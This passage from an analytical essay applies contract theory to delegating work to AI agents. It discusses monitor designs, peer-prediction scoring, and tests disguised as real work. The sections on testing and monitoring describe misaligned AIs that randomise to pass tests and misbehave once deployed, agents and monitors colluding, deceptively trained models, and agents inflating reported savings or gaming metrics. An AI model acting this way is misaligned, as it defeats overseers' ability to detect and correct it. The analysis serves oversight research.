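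The example's most demanding assumption is that an agent's capability reveals its bias. If strong agents were equally likely to have either bias, a client who saw an agent pass the test would learn only that it was strong.

### Reducing a bias or knowing it

Bergemann and colleagues next assume that all agents are equally capable, so an agent can claim any bias it likes. Offering a choice of permissions is then pointless, because the more biased agents want looser caps and the client wants to give them tighter ones. If no possible bias is too large, her best rule is a single cap at

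$$1-\sqrt{\bar b^2+\sigma^2},$$

where b̄ is the average bias she expects and σ² is its variance.

Lowering the square of the agent's average bias loosens the cap as much as an equal cut in the variance. An agent with a bias of exactly 0.3 gets a cap of 0.7, and so does one whose bias is equally likely to be 0.06 or 0.42, because the second agent's lower average offsets its higher variance.

They are complements, so progress on one makes progress on the other more valuable. A less biased agent gets more freedom, so an unexpected bias does more damage. The table compares training procedures that always produce the same bias with procedures that produce a bias 0.1 above or below it.

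| Average bias | Loss if training always hits the average | Loss if training misses by 0.1 either way | Gain from predictable training | Gain from auditing the finished agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0087 | 0.0154 | 0.0068 | 0.0008 |
| 0.3 | 0.0540 | 0.0549 | 0.0009 | 0.0029 |

Bergemann and colleagues call a low variance "interpretability", but I think the word is misleading here because their result compares procedures that produce different agents. Interpretability researchers more often examine an existing agent and report whether its bias is, say, 0.2 or 0.4, which lets the client choose the right cap for it. The last column gives the value of such an audit in the same model. That value is roughly b̄σ², so better alignment, meaning a lower average bias, makes an audit less valuable.

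The difference matters most when bias is large. When the average bias is above about 1/3, the client does better with a slightly less predictable procedure, because the cap restrains the worse agents and the better ones use their freedom well. An accurate audit never hurts her, since she can ignore it.

### Rewards that cost nothing

Carroll's firm has to share its income because pay costs it money, but a developer who scores an AI in training can make the score as large as she likes. Bergemann and colleagues assume that rewards are free and unlimited, and that the agent adds them to whatever it already wants. Such rewards did not help the client who asked a single agent for its bias, but they can be much more useful when a second agent knows something about the first.

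Suppose two AI agents inspect a piece of software that is equally likely to be sound or faulty. If it is sound, neither finds a fault, and if it is faulty, exactly one of them does. Both would like to see a release, but the principal wants to release only sound software. (The probabilities and payoffs are from Bergemann and colleagues.) An agent that found a fault is sure the other found nothing. An agent that found nothing thinks the other also found nothing with probability 2/3. The principal scores each report against the other agent's report:

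| Agent's report | The other reports no fault | The other reports a fault |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| Fault | 1 | −1 |

An agent that found nothing expects a score of 5/9 if it is honest and 1/3 if it lies. An agent that found a fault expects 1 if it is honest and 7/9 if it lies. The principal also subtracts whatever each agent would gain from a release, so neither has a reason to lie, and she releases the software exactly when it is sound. Bergemann and colleagues prove that this method works for any goals and any behaviour the agents are capable of, provided that each type holds different beliefs about the other agents and the principal knows those beliefs. She multiplies the scores by a number large enough that they outweigh everything else the agents want.

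This scheme is Crémer and McLean's side bet with payments that cost the principal nothing, and it too depends on the principal knowing the agents' beliefs. If the agents think the software is sound with probability above 5/7, while the principal assumes 1/2, an agent that found no fault does better by reporting one.

The agents could also collude. If both always report no fault, each scores 7/9, compared with an average of 2/3 for honesty, and the principal releases faulty software half the time. Each would do even better by breaking the agreement, but two copies of one model might keep it. Dishonest reporting can also be stable without an agreement. If one agent always reports a fault and the other never does, neither gains by changing, and the principal never releases anything. Bergemann and colleagues leave mechanisms that rule out such outcomes to later work.

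In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) apply a related method to real language models. They score an answer by how much it helps another model, the expert, to predict a third model's answer. They took an 8-billion-parameter model that earlier training had made deceptive and trained it on these scores. It regained most of its lost truthfulness, even when the expert had only 0.135 billion parameters. A small model asked to judge the answers directly did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times its size, but the prediction-based scores worked better as the gap in size widened.

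Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium if the models share a prior, or an approximate equilibrium if the pool of models is large and diverse. But their experiments concern answers to questions, and a model can answer questions honestly without revealing its goals. To use peer scores to learn about goals, the principal would need agents whose goals provide information about one another's. Copies of a model, or models with similar training, are the obvious candidates, but I would also most expect them to collude.

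### Setting biased agents against each other

The principal can also link the agents' rewards. Suppose two agents each set a budget. Both know the right budget, but the principal knows only that their biases are equal and opposite. She fines each agent 4.5 times the squared difference between their budgets. If the biases are 0.3 and −0.3, they set budgets 0.03 above and 0.03 below the right one, instead of 0.3 above and 0.3 below. She can bring the budgets as close to the right one as she likes by raising the multiplier.

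This works because the right budget lies midway between the two they want. If both agents instead have a bias of 0.3, they agree, pay no fine and overspend by 0.3. If the biases are 0.3 and −0.1, the fine leads both to overspend by 0.1. Bergemann and colleagues construct suitable rewards for cases where one bias falls as the other rises, but only if the exact relationship is known. They leave open how best to link rewards when the biases could be any pair. They also assume the agents' payoffs are quadratic, so that a given reward shifts an agent's choice by a predictable amount.

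Competition can sometimes help a user who controls no rewards. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a doctor who can consult several AI models, each biased towards one company's drugs. If every drug has a model that favours it by the same amount, the biases cancel out and the average of the models' utilities matches the doctor's. The paper's general condition is that some weighted average of the models' utilities is within ε of the user's, apart from a constant.

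In one version, the models commit to how they will converse, and the user then picks the one that serves her best. Suppose she ends up more than 2ε worse off than she would be with a perfectly aligned model. Any of the models could then get her to pick it by behaving as an aligned model would. On the weighted average, that outcome would be better for the models, so at least one of them would gain by switching, and the original situation was not an equilibrium. In every equilibrium, therefore, she gets within 2ε of what a perfectly aligned model would give her, without having to learn any model's objective.

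To test the condition, Collina and colleagues wrote 100 variations of a prompt asking a language model to rate films, and compared the results with average human ratings. The best weighted mixture had about a quarter of the squared error of the best single variation, while a plain average did worse than that variation. Rewording a prompt probably produces errors in many directions, which makes them easier to cancel. If all the models err in the same direction, no mixture cancels the error. Mazeika's team found that the preferences of larger models resemble one another even across companies, which is a reason not to assume that rival models' biases will cancel.

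Collina and colleagues acknowledge that they ask a lot of the participants. The models must reach an equilibrium that may be hard to compute, and the user must draw the right conclusions from the models' output.

### Letting a weaker overseer set the reward

Developers increasingly use a weaker but more trusted AI to supervise a stronger one. In Bergemann and colleagues' version, the monitor can see the stronger agent's bias, perhaps by reading its reasoning, but doesn't know the right action. The monitor may also be biased. They compare three levels of authority, and the table gives the client's loss under each when the monitor's bias is 0.1.

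| What the monitor may do | Loss if the agent is unbiased | Loss if the agent's bias is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Approve the agent or impose a budget of 1/2 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Choose which budgets to permit | 0.003 | 0.063 |
| Set any reward | 0.01 | 0.01 |

If the monitor fully controls the reward, it replaces the agent's bias with its own. This is worthwhile when the agent is badly biased, but not otherwise.

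The client can do better by restricting the monitor to a prepared list of reward rules, one for each bias the agent might have. Each rule charges the agent twice the stated bias per unit, as before, and allows two extreme budgets outside the normal range. If the monitor can be biased by up to 0.1, the extremes could be 1.6 and −0.6, or $260,000 and $40,000 on the original scale. If the monitor reports the agent's bias correctly, the agent never prefers an extreme budget. If the monitor understates the bias, the agent chooses $260,000 when the right budget is near the top of the normal range. If the monitor overstates it, the agent chooses $40,000 when the right budget is near the bottom.

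A monitor with a bias of 0.1 tells the truth about the agent's bias. Understating it by 0.1 would make the agent overspend by the amount the monitor wants, but the agent would then choose $260,000 one time in ten, and the monitor's loss would be 0.030 instead of 0.010. When the monitor tells the truth, the agent's bias disappears and the client loses nothing. She needs to know only a limit on the monitor's bias.

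The threat depends on the monitor judging the agent's bias correctly. If the monitor honestly misjudges the bias by 0.05, the agent takes an extreme budget one time in twenty, and the client's loss rises from zero to 0.022. The monitor and the agent could also collude. The monitor could understate the agent's bias in return for the agent avoiding the extremes, and both would gain. Newer models also give a monitor less written reasoning to read.

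These schemes all work only if the agent responds to reward as the model assumes. If the agent gives the reward half the weight the client expects, a charge meant to cancel a bias of 0.4 leaves a bias of 0.2. I also doubt that free rewards work the same way inside and outside training. A developer can set a training score at will, but training changes what the agent wants, whereas the agent in the model keeps its original bias and weighs the reward against it. Outside training, the experiments that offered money gave little sign that current AI models would respond to such a reward.

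### Tests that look like real work

In *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024) study a principal who can test an AI and decide whether to deploy it, but can't reward it, punish it or restrict what it does. A misaligned AI that recognises a test will behave well until it has passed, so she makes the tests look like the real task and wipes the AI's memory after each one. The AI knows how many tests there are but can't tell whether it is in one.

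If the AI behaves well every time, it will also behave well when the task is real, which it doesn't want. If it always misbehaves, she never deploys it. It therefore does best by choosing at random. Suppose it gains R from misbehaving on the real task, loses 1 from behaving well there, and gets 0 if she doesn't deploy it. If she deploys only after N perfect tests, it behaves well with probability

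$$p = \frac{N}{N+1}\cdot\frac{R}{R+1}.$$

An aligned AI always passes the tests. With R = 1 and one test, a misaligned AI behaves well, and so passes, 25% of the time. With three tests, it behaves well 37.5% of the time in each but passes all three only 5% of the time. With ten, it behaves well more often in each test, but its chance of passing them all is about 0.04%.

Sometimes the principal would rather deploy a misaligned AI that mostly behaves. If R is 4, the AI will behave up to 80% of the time to get deployed. If good behaviour benefits her as much as bad behaviour harms her, she benefits overall from running many tests and deploying any AI whose pass rate meets a threshold slightly below 80%. She has to commit to this rule, because an AI that knows she will deploy it anyway has no reason to behave. Screening out misaligned AIs needs no such commitment.

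Wiping the AI's memory matters more. Chen and colleagues also consider an AI that remembers its tests but doesn't know how many there will be. If the principal can't commit to a random number of tests, the AI's good behaviour tells her nothing, because she will stop testing at some point and the AI can behave well until then.

The AI may still notice clues about whether it is being tested. Chen and colleagues show that enough tests will catch a misaligned AI as long as every clue it could find in the real task also appears in tests with some minimum probability. If some clue appears only in the real task, the AI can misbehave only when it sees that clue. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) shows that extra tests may then make no difference. If the AI sometimes recognises tests but never the real task, more tests can still help. Claude Sonnet 4.5's apparently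 perfect results show why a developer can't assume that either condition holds.

The tests also have to contain something the AI wants. Chen and colleagues' misaligned AI has one bad action, and every test offers it. A principal who doesn't know the AI's objective has to guess which opportunities would tempt it. If she guesses wrong, the AI passes every test without having to hide anything.

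## Are worst-case designs practical for delegating to AI?

A firm that hires an AI agent usually deals with both the company that supplies it, which wants money and signs contracts, and the model that does the work, which may have no objective that a contract can reward. Even Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, who model the two as one, write that AI agents' responsiveness to incentives is "less clear" than human workers' and depends on training. I think a worst-case contract with the company is workable if the firm can measure results and limit side payments, but the case for paying the model itself is much weaker.

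### A contract with the supplier

Suppose a manufacturer uses an AI agent to buy parts and pays the agent's supplier 20% of whatever the agent saves. The manufacturer knows one tactic the agent can use, such as asking more sellers for quotes. This tactic saves 1,000 and costs the supplier 50, mostly for computing. The agent may have other tactics that the manufacturer hasn't thought of.

The known tactic earns the supplier 200 − 50 = 150, so the supplier will switch to another tactic only if it earns at least as much. The buyer keeps 4 for every 1 she pays out, so she can count on at least 4 × 150 = 600. The 20% share is close to the best share, 22%, which guarantees 603.

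A seller might pay the supplier on the side to negotiate less aggressively. A side payment is a private benefit, so it adds to the cost in the formula for the guarantee. If side payments can reach 100, the supplier may accept as little as 50 from the buyer, and the buyer's guarantee falls to 200. If they can reach 150, the guarantee falls to zero.

| Supplier's share | Buyer's payoff if the agent has only the known tactic | Guarantee, no side payments | Guarantee, side payments up to 100 | Guarantee, side payments up to 150 |
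|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 950 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 900 | 450 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 800 | 600 | 200 | 0 |
| 39% | 610 | 532 | 375 | 297 |
| 45% | 550 | 489 | 367 | 306 |

A higher share protects the buyer only if something else limits side payments. Suppose the whole saving of 1,000 comes at one seller's expense. Under the 20% share, that seller can pay the supplier 150 to go easy and still be 850 better off. Under a 45% share, the seller would have to pay 400, which it can also afford. Even if the supplier kept all the savings, it would earn only 950, and the seller could match that and have 50 left.

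Side payments are less of a danger when the savings come from cutting waste. If the agent cancels orders for 1,000 worth of unneeded parts, a seller with a 10% profit margin loses only 100 in profit, so it would pay at most 100 to prevent the cancellation. When the savings come out of the seller's profit instead, the buyer needs audits or penalties that make large side payments too risky.

### Can anyone measure the savings?

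Income can be observed in a bank account, but savings can't be observed directly because they depend on what the buyer would have paid otherwise. The agent might make its savings look larger by comparing its prices with an outdated catalogue, or by encouraging sellers to quote high and then offer a discount. It might also buy cheaper parts that wear out sooner.

If the agent can overstate its savings by up to M, the buyer's guarantee falls to 600 − M, which reaches zero when M is 600. The supplier still needs measured savings of 750 to earn its 150, but up to M of those savings may not be real.

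AI companies already report some of the quantities they charge for. Most charge by the token, a short chunk of text, and users can't see how the model divided its answer into tokens. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) gives an example in which a model produces the answer "Damascus" as two tokens and the provider bills for four. The paper proposes charging by the character, which users can count themselves.

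The buyer could likewise set the comparison price from her own past invoices before the agent starts. This makes the savings harder to fake, but it also rewards the supplier for luck. If she usually spends 10,000 and market prices fall by 10%, the supplier collects 200 without having done anything to lower her costs. She could update the comparison price using quotes from sellers that the agent doesn't deal with, at some expense. She would also need to account for quality separately, for example by deducting a fixed amount for each faulty part.

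### Paying for text when costs are unknown

*Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts* (Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen, 2024) studies a client who, unlike the buyer in the example, doesn't know what the supplier's known tactic costs. She pays a company for generated text and wants it to use its best model. The company could secretly use a cheaper one, and she can't tell from a single bad answer because models' answers vary. She knows from past data how often each model earns each quality score, but all she knows about costs is that better models cost more to run and that the best costs at most b more than the cheapest.

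On a task graded pass or fail, the best model might pass 60% of the time and the cheapest 50%. If b, the largest possible difference in their costs, is 1 cent, the client must pay 10 cents per pass. The company then receives 1 cent more on average by using the best model, which covers the difference in cost. The closer the models' pass rates, the more the client has to pay.

With many possible scores, the client should pay for the scores that are good evidence of the best model. Saig and colleagues prove that her problem is the same as designing a statistical test. Let R be the test's two error rates added together: the chance of crediting a cheaper model's answer to the best model, for whichever cheaper model fools the test most often, and the chance of failing to credit the best model's own answer. The contract with the lowest possible maximum payment uses the test that minimises R, and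 that maximum is

$$\frac{b}{1-R}.$$

In the pass-or-fail example, R is 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9, which again gives 10 cents. If a higher score is always stronger evidence of a better model, the contract pays a fixed amount above some score and nothing below it. Not knowing the costs therefore leads to a different kind of contract than not knowing the actions.

To see what this protection costs, Saig and colleagues computed contracts for Meta's Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and for their code-writing versions. They estimated running costs from electricity use. Not knowing these costs raised the payment for a correct answer by 14.9% on one set of programming problems and 14.7% on another. The easier set required higher payments because the largest model's lead over the others was smaller.

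The paper also used a benchmark of 80 multi-part questions, with GPT-4 scoring the answers from 1 to 10. When the aim was to minimise the average payment, that payment rose by 15%, from $4.19 to $4.82 per million tokens. When the aim was to minimise the largest payment, the paper reports a 1.7% rise, but the payments it lists, 6.16 and 6.63, differ by 7.6%. When the aim was to keep payments steady, their standard deviation rose by 6.7%.

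The extra cost was modest partly because the range of possible costs was narrow. In general, the largest payment can be up to b/a times what it would be if the client knew the costs, where a is the smallest gap between the best model's cost and any other's. No company was paid under these contracts, and Saig and colleagues acknowledge that benchmark questions are less varied than real ones.

The client must also know every model the company might use. Suppose the company has one more, which costs as little as the cheapest and passes 55% of the time. At 10 cents per pass, the company earns 5.5 cents from this model. If the best model costs 1 cent more to run, the company earns only 5 cents from it, so it switches. The client still has some protection, because with only two possible results her contract is a fixed share of the value. If a pass is worth $1 to her, then by Carroll's argument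 she gets at least 45 cents on average. A contract that pays only above some score has no such protection in general.

### Newer models and newer contracts

Llama 2 dates from 2023, so these numbers don't reflect current prices. A follow-up paper, *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026), lets the client run a cheap check first and pay for a better one only when it is worthwhile. Its data come from GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o Mini and GPT-4o answering 805 prompts. The cheap check was whether an answer exceeded 250 characters. The best contract paid 3 cents for a long answer without further inspection, and 47 cents for a short one that a judge preferred to GPT-4's. It left the client 14% better off than the best contract without a second check.

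They also used data from six OpenAI models, up to GPT-5, fixing software bugs. The cheapest arrangement ran 3 tests at first and 17 in the extended check. These models are newer than Llama 2, but in this setup the client knows the costs. The 2024 contracts' protection against unknown costs has not yet been tested in a comparable way on recent models.

Inspection can also cost as much as the work is worth. In one of their examples, the job creates a surplus of 1, inspection costs 1, and the client learns nothing without inspecting, so no contract lets her gain from the job.

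Clients can also leave. Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar (2026) show in *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* that this can make two sensible payment rules fail. Suppose the client pays for each success but stops after the first, as she might if she wanted a single theorem proved. The company then gets one payment whichever model it uses. In the benchmark data they cite, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeds 61% of the time at a cost of 27.03 per attempt, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeds 50% of the time at 8.05. Reaching the first success costs about 44 on average with Opus and 16 with Sonnet, so the company prefers Sonnet.

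The other rule pays only if every task succeeds. If the client leaves after the first failure, the company never gets paid, so it again uses the cheaper model. Velasevic and colleagues base the final payment on how strongly all the results together indicate that the company used the better model, and prove that such a contract works no matter when the client stops. Their theory covers a choice between two ways of serving the client.

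### Paying the model itself

A model that responds to incentives in a game may not work harder for them on a real task. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Kirshner and colleagues in which language models played both principals offering contracts and agents choosing how much costly effort to make. The principals preferred enforceable incentives to contracts based on trust, and the models' behaviour came closer to theoretical predictions when they deliberated more. But when other researchers offered models money for real tasks, they found no detectable improvement.

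Su also simulated an agent whose computing budget and permissions depended on its verified record. The return on resources rose from 7.09 to 16.67, and the rate at which the agent gamed its performance measure fell from 33% to 12%. The simulated agent responds to incentives because Su programmed it to, so the result can't show whether real models would.

Limits work here whatever the agent's objective is. If the buyer caps the size of each purchase and approves every new seller herself, she also reduces what a seller would pay the supplier, which strengthens the contract with the company.

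### How much does the caution cost?

The 20% share guarantees the buyer 600 even if the agent has a tactic that costs nothing and saves exactly 750, but she may never encounter that case. If the agent has only the known tactic, she would keep 950 with a 5% share and 800 with the 20% share. The guarantee would then cost her 150, or about 16% of what she could have earned.

That seems a fair price to me, since the 5% share guarantees nothing. She can also buy less protection with a 10% share, which costs her only 50 if the agent has no other tactics and still guarantees 450. But the price rises steeply as she trusts the agent less. The 45% share, which guards against side payments of 150, costs her 400 if there are none.

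Fixed shares can fall further short of the best contract when the agent has several known actions. The delegate in the first example, who could work moderately or hard, works hard only if he gets at least half the income. This leaves the firm with 3, while the best contract leaves it 3.5. Dütting and colleagues show in *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* that with n actions, the best contract can earn the principal up to n times as much as the best fixed share.

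The following example, built from their construction, nearly reaches this limit with three actions. Each action always produces the same output.

| Output | Cost to the agent | Surplus | Share needed to induce it | What the principal keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0% | 1 |
| 10 | 8.1 | 1.9 | 90% | 1 |
| 100 | 97.2 | 2.8 | 99% | 1 |

Each better action creates more surplus, but the share needed to induce it gives all the extra surplus to the agent. A bonus of 97.2 for an output of 100 would leave the principal 2.8.

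These numbers have to be extreme to produce a large loss. Dütting and colleagues also prove that the loss is at most proportional to the logarithm of the ratio between the highest and lowest average outputs, and that the same bound holds for the ratio between the highest and lowest costs. The loss can therefore be large only if there are many actions and both outputs and costs vary widely. When an AI supplier chooses between two models, the loss is at most a factor of two. It could be larger for an agent with thousands of tactics, but few principals would know all those tactics well enough to design a better contract.

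### Where should the set end?

The principal can also be wrong about what is possible. Ball and Kattwinkel (2024), in *Robust Robustness*, consider a seller who knows only that the median buyer values her product at, say, 100. She guarantees herself the most by charging 100, because at least half of buyers will pay that, which gives her an average of at least 50 per buyer. If the median is actually 99, every buyer might value the product at 99, and she would sell nothing.

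They call a guarantee robust if it still roughly holds when the truth lies just outside the ambiguity set. They re-examine published max-min designs for selling, persuasion, delegation and moral hazard, and find that many fail this test. The designs often fit one exact worst case, like the price of 100, and the guarantee fails if that case changes slightly.

Planning for a median of 95 instead leaves the same problem if the true median is 94.9. Ball and Kattwinkel recommend adding every distribution within a fixed distance of the original set, where a shift in probability counts as small if it involves few buyers or small changes in value. The new guarantee is lower, but it no longer collapses when the true distribution is just outside the original set.

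In the purchasing example, the 5% share has this weakness and the 20% share doesn't, at least when the buyer is wrong about the cost. If the known tactic costs 51 instead of 50, a supplier on a 5% share stops using it, and the buyer gets nothing. With a 20% share, her guarantee drops only to 596. Errors still matter with the 20% share, because each extra 1 of cost or side payment lowers the guarantee by 4.

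Making the set very large causes a different problem. Suppose the buyer allows for side payments of any size. Every share now has a guarantee of zero, and so does not hiring the supplier at all. The max-min criterion treats these choices as equally good, even though a 20% share never does worse than not hiring and earns her 800 if the supplier is honest and has only the known tactic. (This assumes the agent can do no harm beyond saving nothing.)

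Kambhampati (2026), in *Lexicographic Robustness and the Efficiency of Optimal Mechanisms*, proposes ways to break such ties. The mildest rules out a design if another always does at least as well and sometimes does better. The strictest compares two designs by their worst cases, then by their second-worst cases if those are equal, and so on. If the buyer considers three cases, with side payments of zero, up to 100 or any size, every share guarantees her zero in the last case. She then chooses 39%, which has the highest guarantee when side payments are at most 100.

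Kambhampati finds that this refinement selects efficient designs for selling to a single buyer and for auctions, but that a profit-maximising firm using it to provide a public good may almost never produce the good when there are many people. The paper doesn't apply the refinement to contracts with hidden actions.

The hardest choice is where to put the boundary, and the theory leaves that to the principal. Different kinds of ignorance can lead to the same type of contract, which helps a little, but the size of the share still changes. In the purchasing example, the share would be 5% if the buyer were unsure only of the odds, as in Zuo's model, and 22% if unknown tactics were possible.

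I think the buyer should calculate how large a side payment each share protects her against, instead of first deciding how large a side payment is possible. A 20% share protects her until side payments reach 150, and a 39% share until they reach 340. She can then ask whether her audits would catch payments of that size. She still has to make a judgement, but only about one number, and an auditor can help with it.

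### Judging each job separately

A buyer who is willing to use probabilities may hire a supplier that she would reject under the max-min criterion. Suppose she would save 400 by doing her own purchasing. If she allows for side payments of 150, the best guarantee from hiring the supplier is 306, so under the max-min criterion she shouldn't hire it. Now suppose she thinks that with probability q a seller pays off the supplier and she saves nothing, and that otherwise the 20% share earns her 800. Hiring is then worth 800(1 − q), which is more than 400 when q is below 1/2. She only needs a reason to think q is well below 1/2, not an exact value.

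*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* develops this kind of comparison for AI. It weighs how closely the agent's goals match the principal's, how accurate the agent's beliefs are, and the agent's reach, the paper's term for the options and problems it can access. The purchasing agent may know prices better than the buyer and contact a thousand sellers overnight. These advantages can make up for differences between its goals and hers.

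Reach can also be a drawback. The agent may have options she lacks, such as sophisticated manipulation, and it may get her into high-stakes automated negotiations that she would never have entered. She therefore has to compare the problems each of them would face, as well as how well each would handle a given problem.

In the paper, handing over every decision requires near-perfect alignment. The buyer would have to agree with the agent's preferences between any two actions once she learned its beliefs and goals, and few buyers will ever be in that position.

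When the probabilities are reasonable, this approach is less wasteful than planning for the worst, but like other Bayesian methods it can't protect the buyer from a kind of agent she has left out. I would use it for jobs where the possible losses are limited, and keep the worst-case calculation as a check on how much the buyer could lose.

### Learning a contract from results

A firm with many similar jobs could also find a good contract by trial and error. Researchers usually measure the loss from learning as regret, the total by which a principal earns less than the best single contract would have earned her. Dütting and colleagues report results by Zhu and colleagues (2023) for a principal whose agents are drawn at random from a fixed population that she knows nothing about. She offers a contract each round and sees only the result.

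If a principal offers only fixed-share contracts, her regret, meaning her total shortfall against the best such contract, grows roughly as S<sup>2/3</sup> over S rounds. If she can offer any contract and there are m possible results, no method can keep her regret against the best contract below roughly S<sup>1−1/(m+2)</sup>. With payoffs scaled from 0 to 1 and constant factors ignored, she needs about a thousand rounds to bring her average shortfall to 0.1 with fixed shares, and about a trillion with unrestricted contracts and ten possible results.

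Fixed shares are easier to learn because a share slightly above the best one costs the principal only slightly more, whereas other contracts may have no safe direction for small errors. This argument for fixed shares does not depend on worst cases. Bacchiocchi and colleagues also give a learning method that works when agents only roughly maximise their pay, and it performs similarly even if the principal does not know the value of each outcome in advance.

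*Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) simulates this kind of learning with an AI agent that chooses a model and how much text to generate before answering. The simulation uses performance data from two benchmarks, one of mathematics problems and one of questions across many subjects. The principal's share and the agent's choices both moved towards what the theory predicts. The main model assumes checking the answers costs nothing.

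The purchasing supplier could exploit a buyer who learns this way. It would use the known tactic for any share above 5%, but if its agent saves nothing whenever the share is below 20%, the buyer will conclude that she has to pay 20%, and the supplier will earn 150 each time instead of almost nothing. The learning results rule this out by assuming that each agent maximises its pay for the current round. They also assume a fixed population, while suppliers replace their models every few months.

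Trial and error is also poor at finding rare harms. Suppose a hidden goal leads the agent to cause a loss of 300,000 once in every 10,000 jobs. That costs the buyer 30 per job on average, but she has a 90% chance of seeing no such loss in her first 1,000 jobs. She can therefore use trial and error to tune the share she pays, but she needs other ways to look for dangerous objectives.

### Has anyone tried it?

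There appears to be no published field trial of a worst-case contract with an AI agent. The contracts for generated text come from calculations on benchmark data, and the learned shares come from simulations. Su leaves live products for later work.

Payment by result, without the worst-case mathematics, is closer to market practice. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen report that several prominent AI providers now promote it. For recruitment, Amazon's 2026 guidance for companies adopting AI agents suggests a fixed payment for each candidate successfully screened and another for each successful hire. This is advice to customers, so it doesn't show that such payments improve the work.

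Products that run agents for long periods do not yet reward the agents for results. According to Su, Meta's Muse and similar assistants have accounts, permissions and subscription tiers, but the user sets the permissions and buys the tier. The agent can't gain or lose either through its performance.

Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen think the spread of payment by result depends on competition. They expect that if a few companies come to dominate the market, only customers with enough bargaining power to set their own terms will be able to pay by result. A hospital group or a large manufacturer might be the first to negotiate a contract like the one in the purchasing example, while small firms would keep paying per token.
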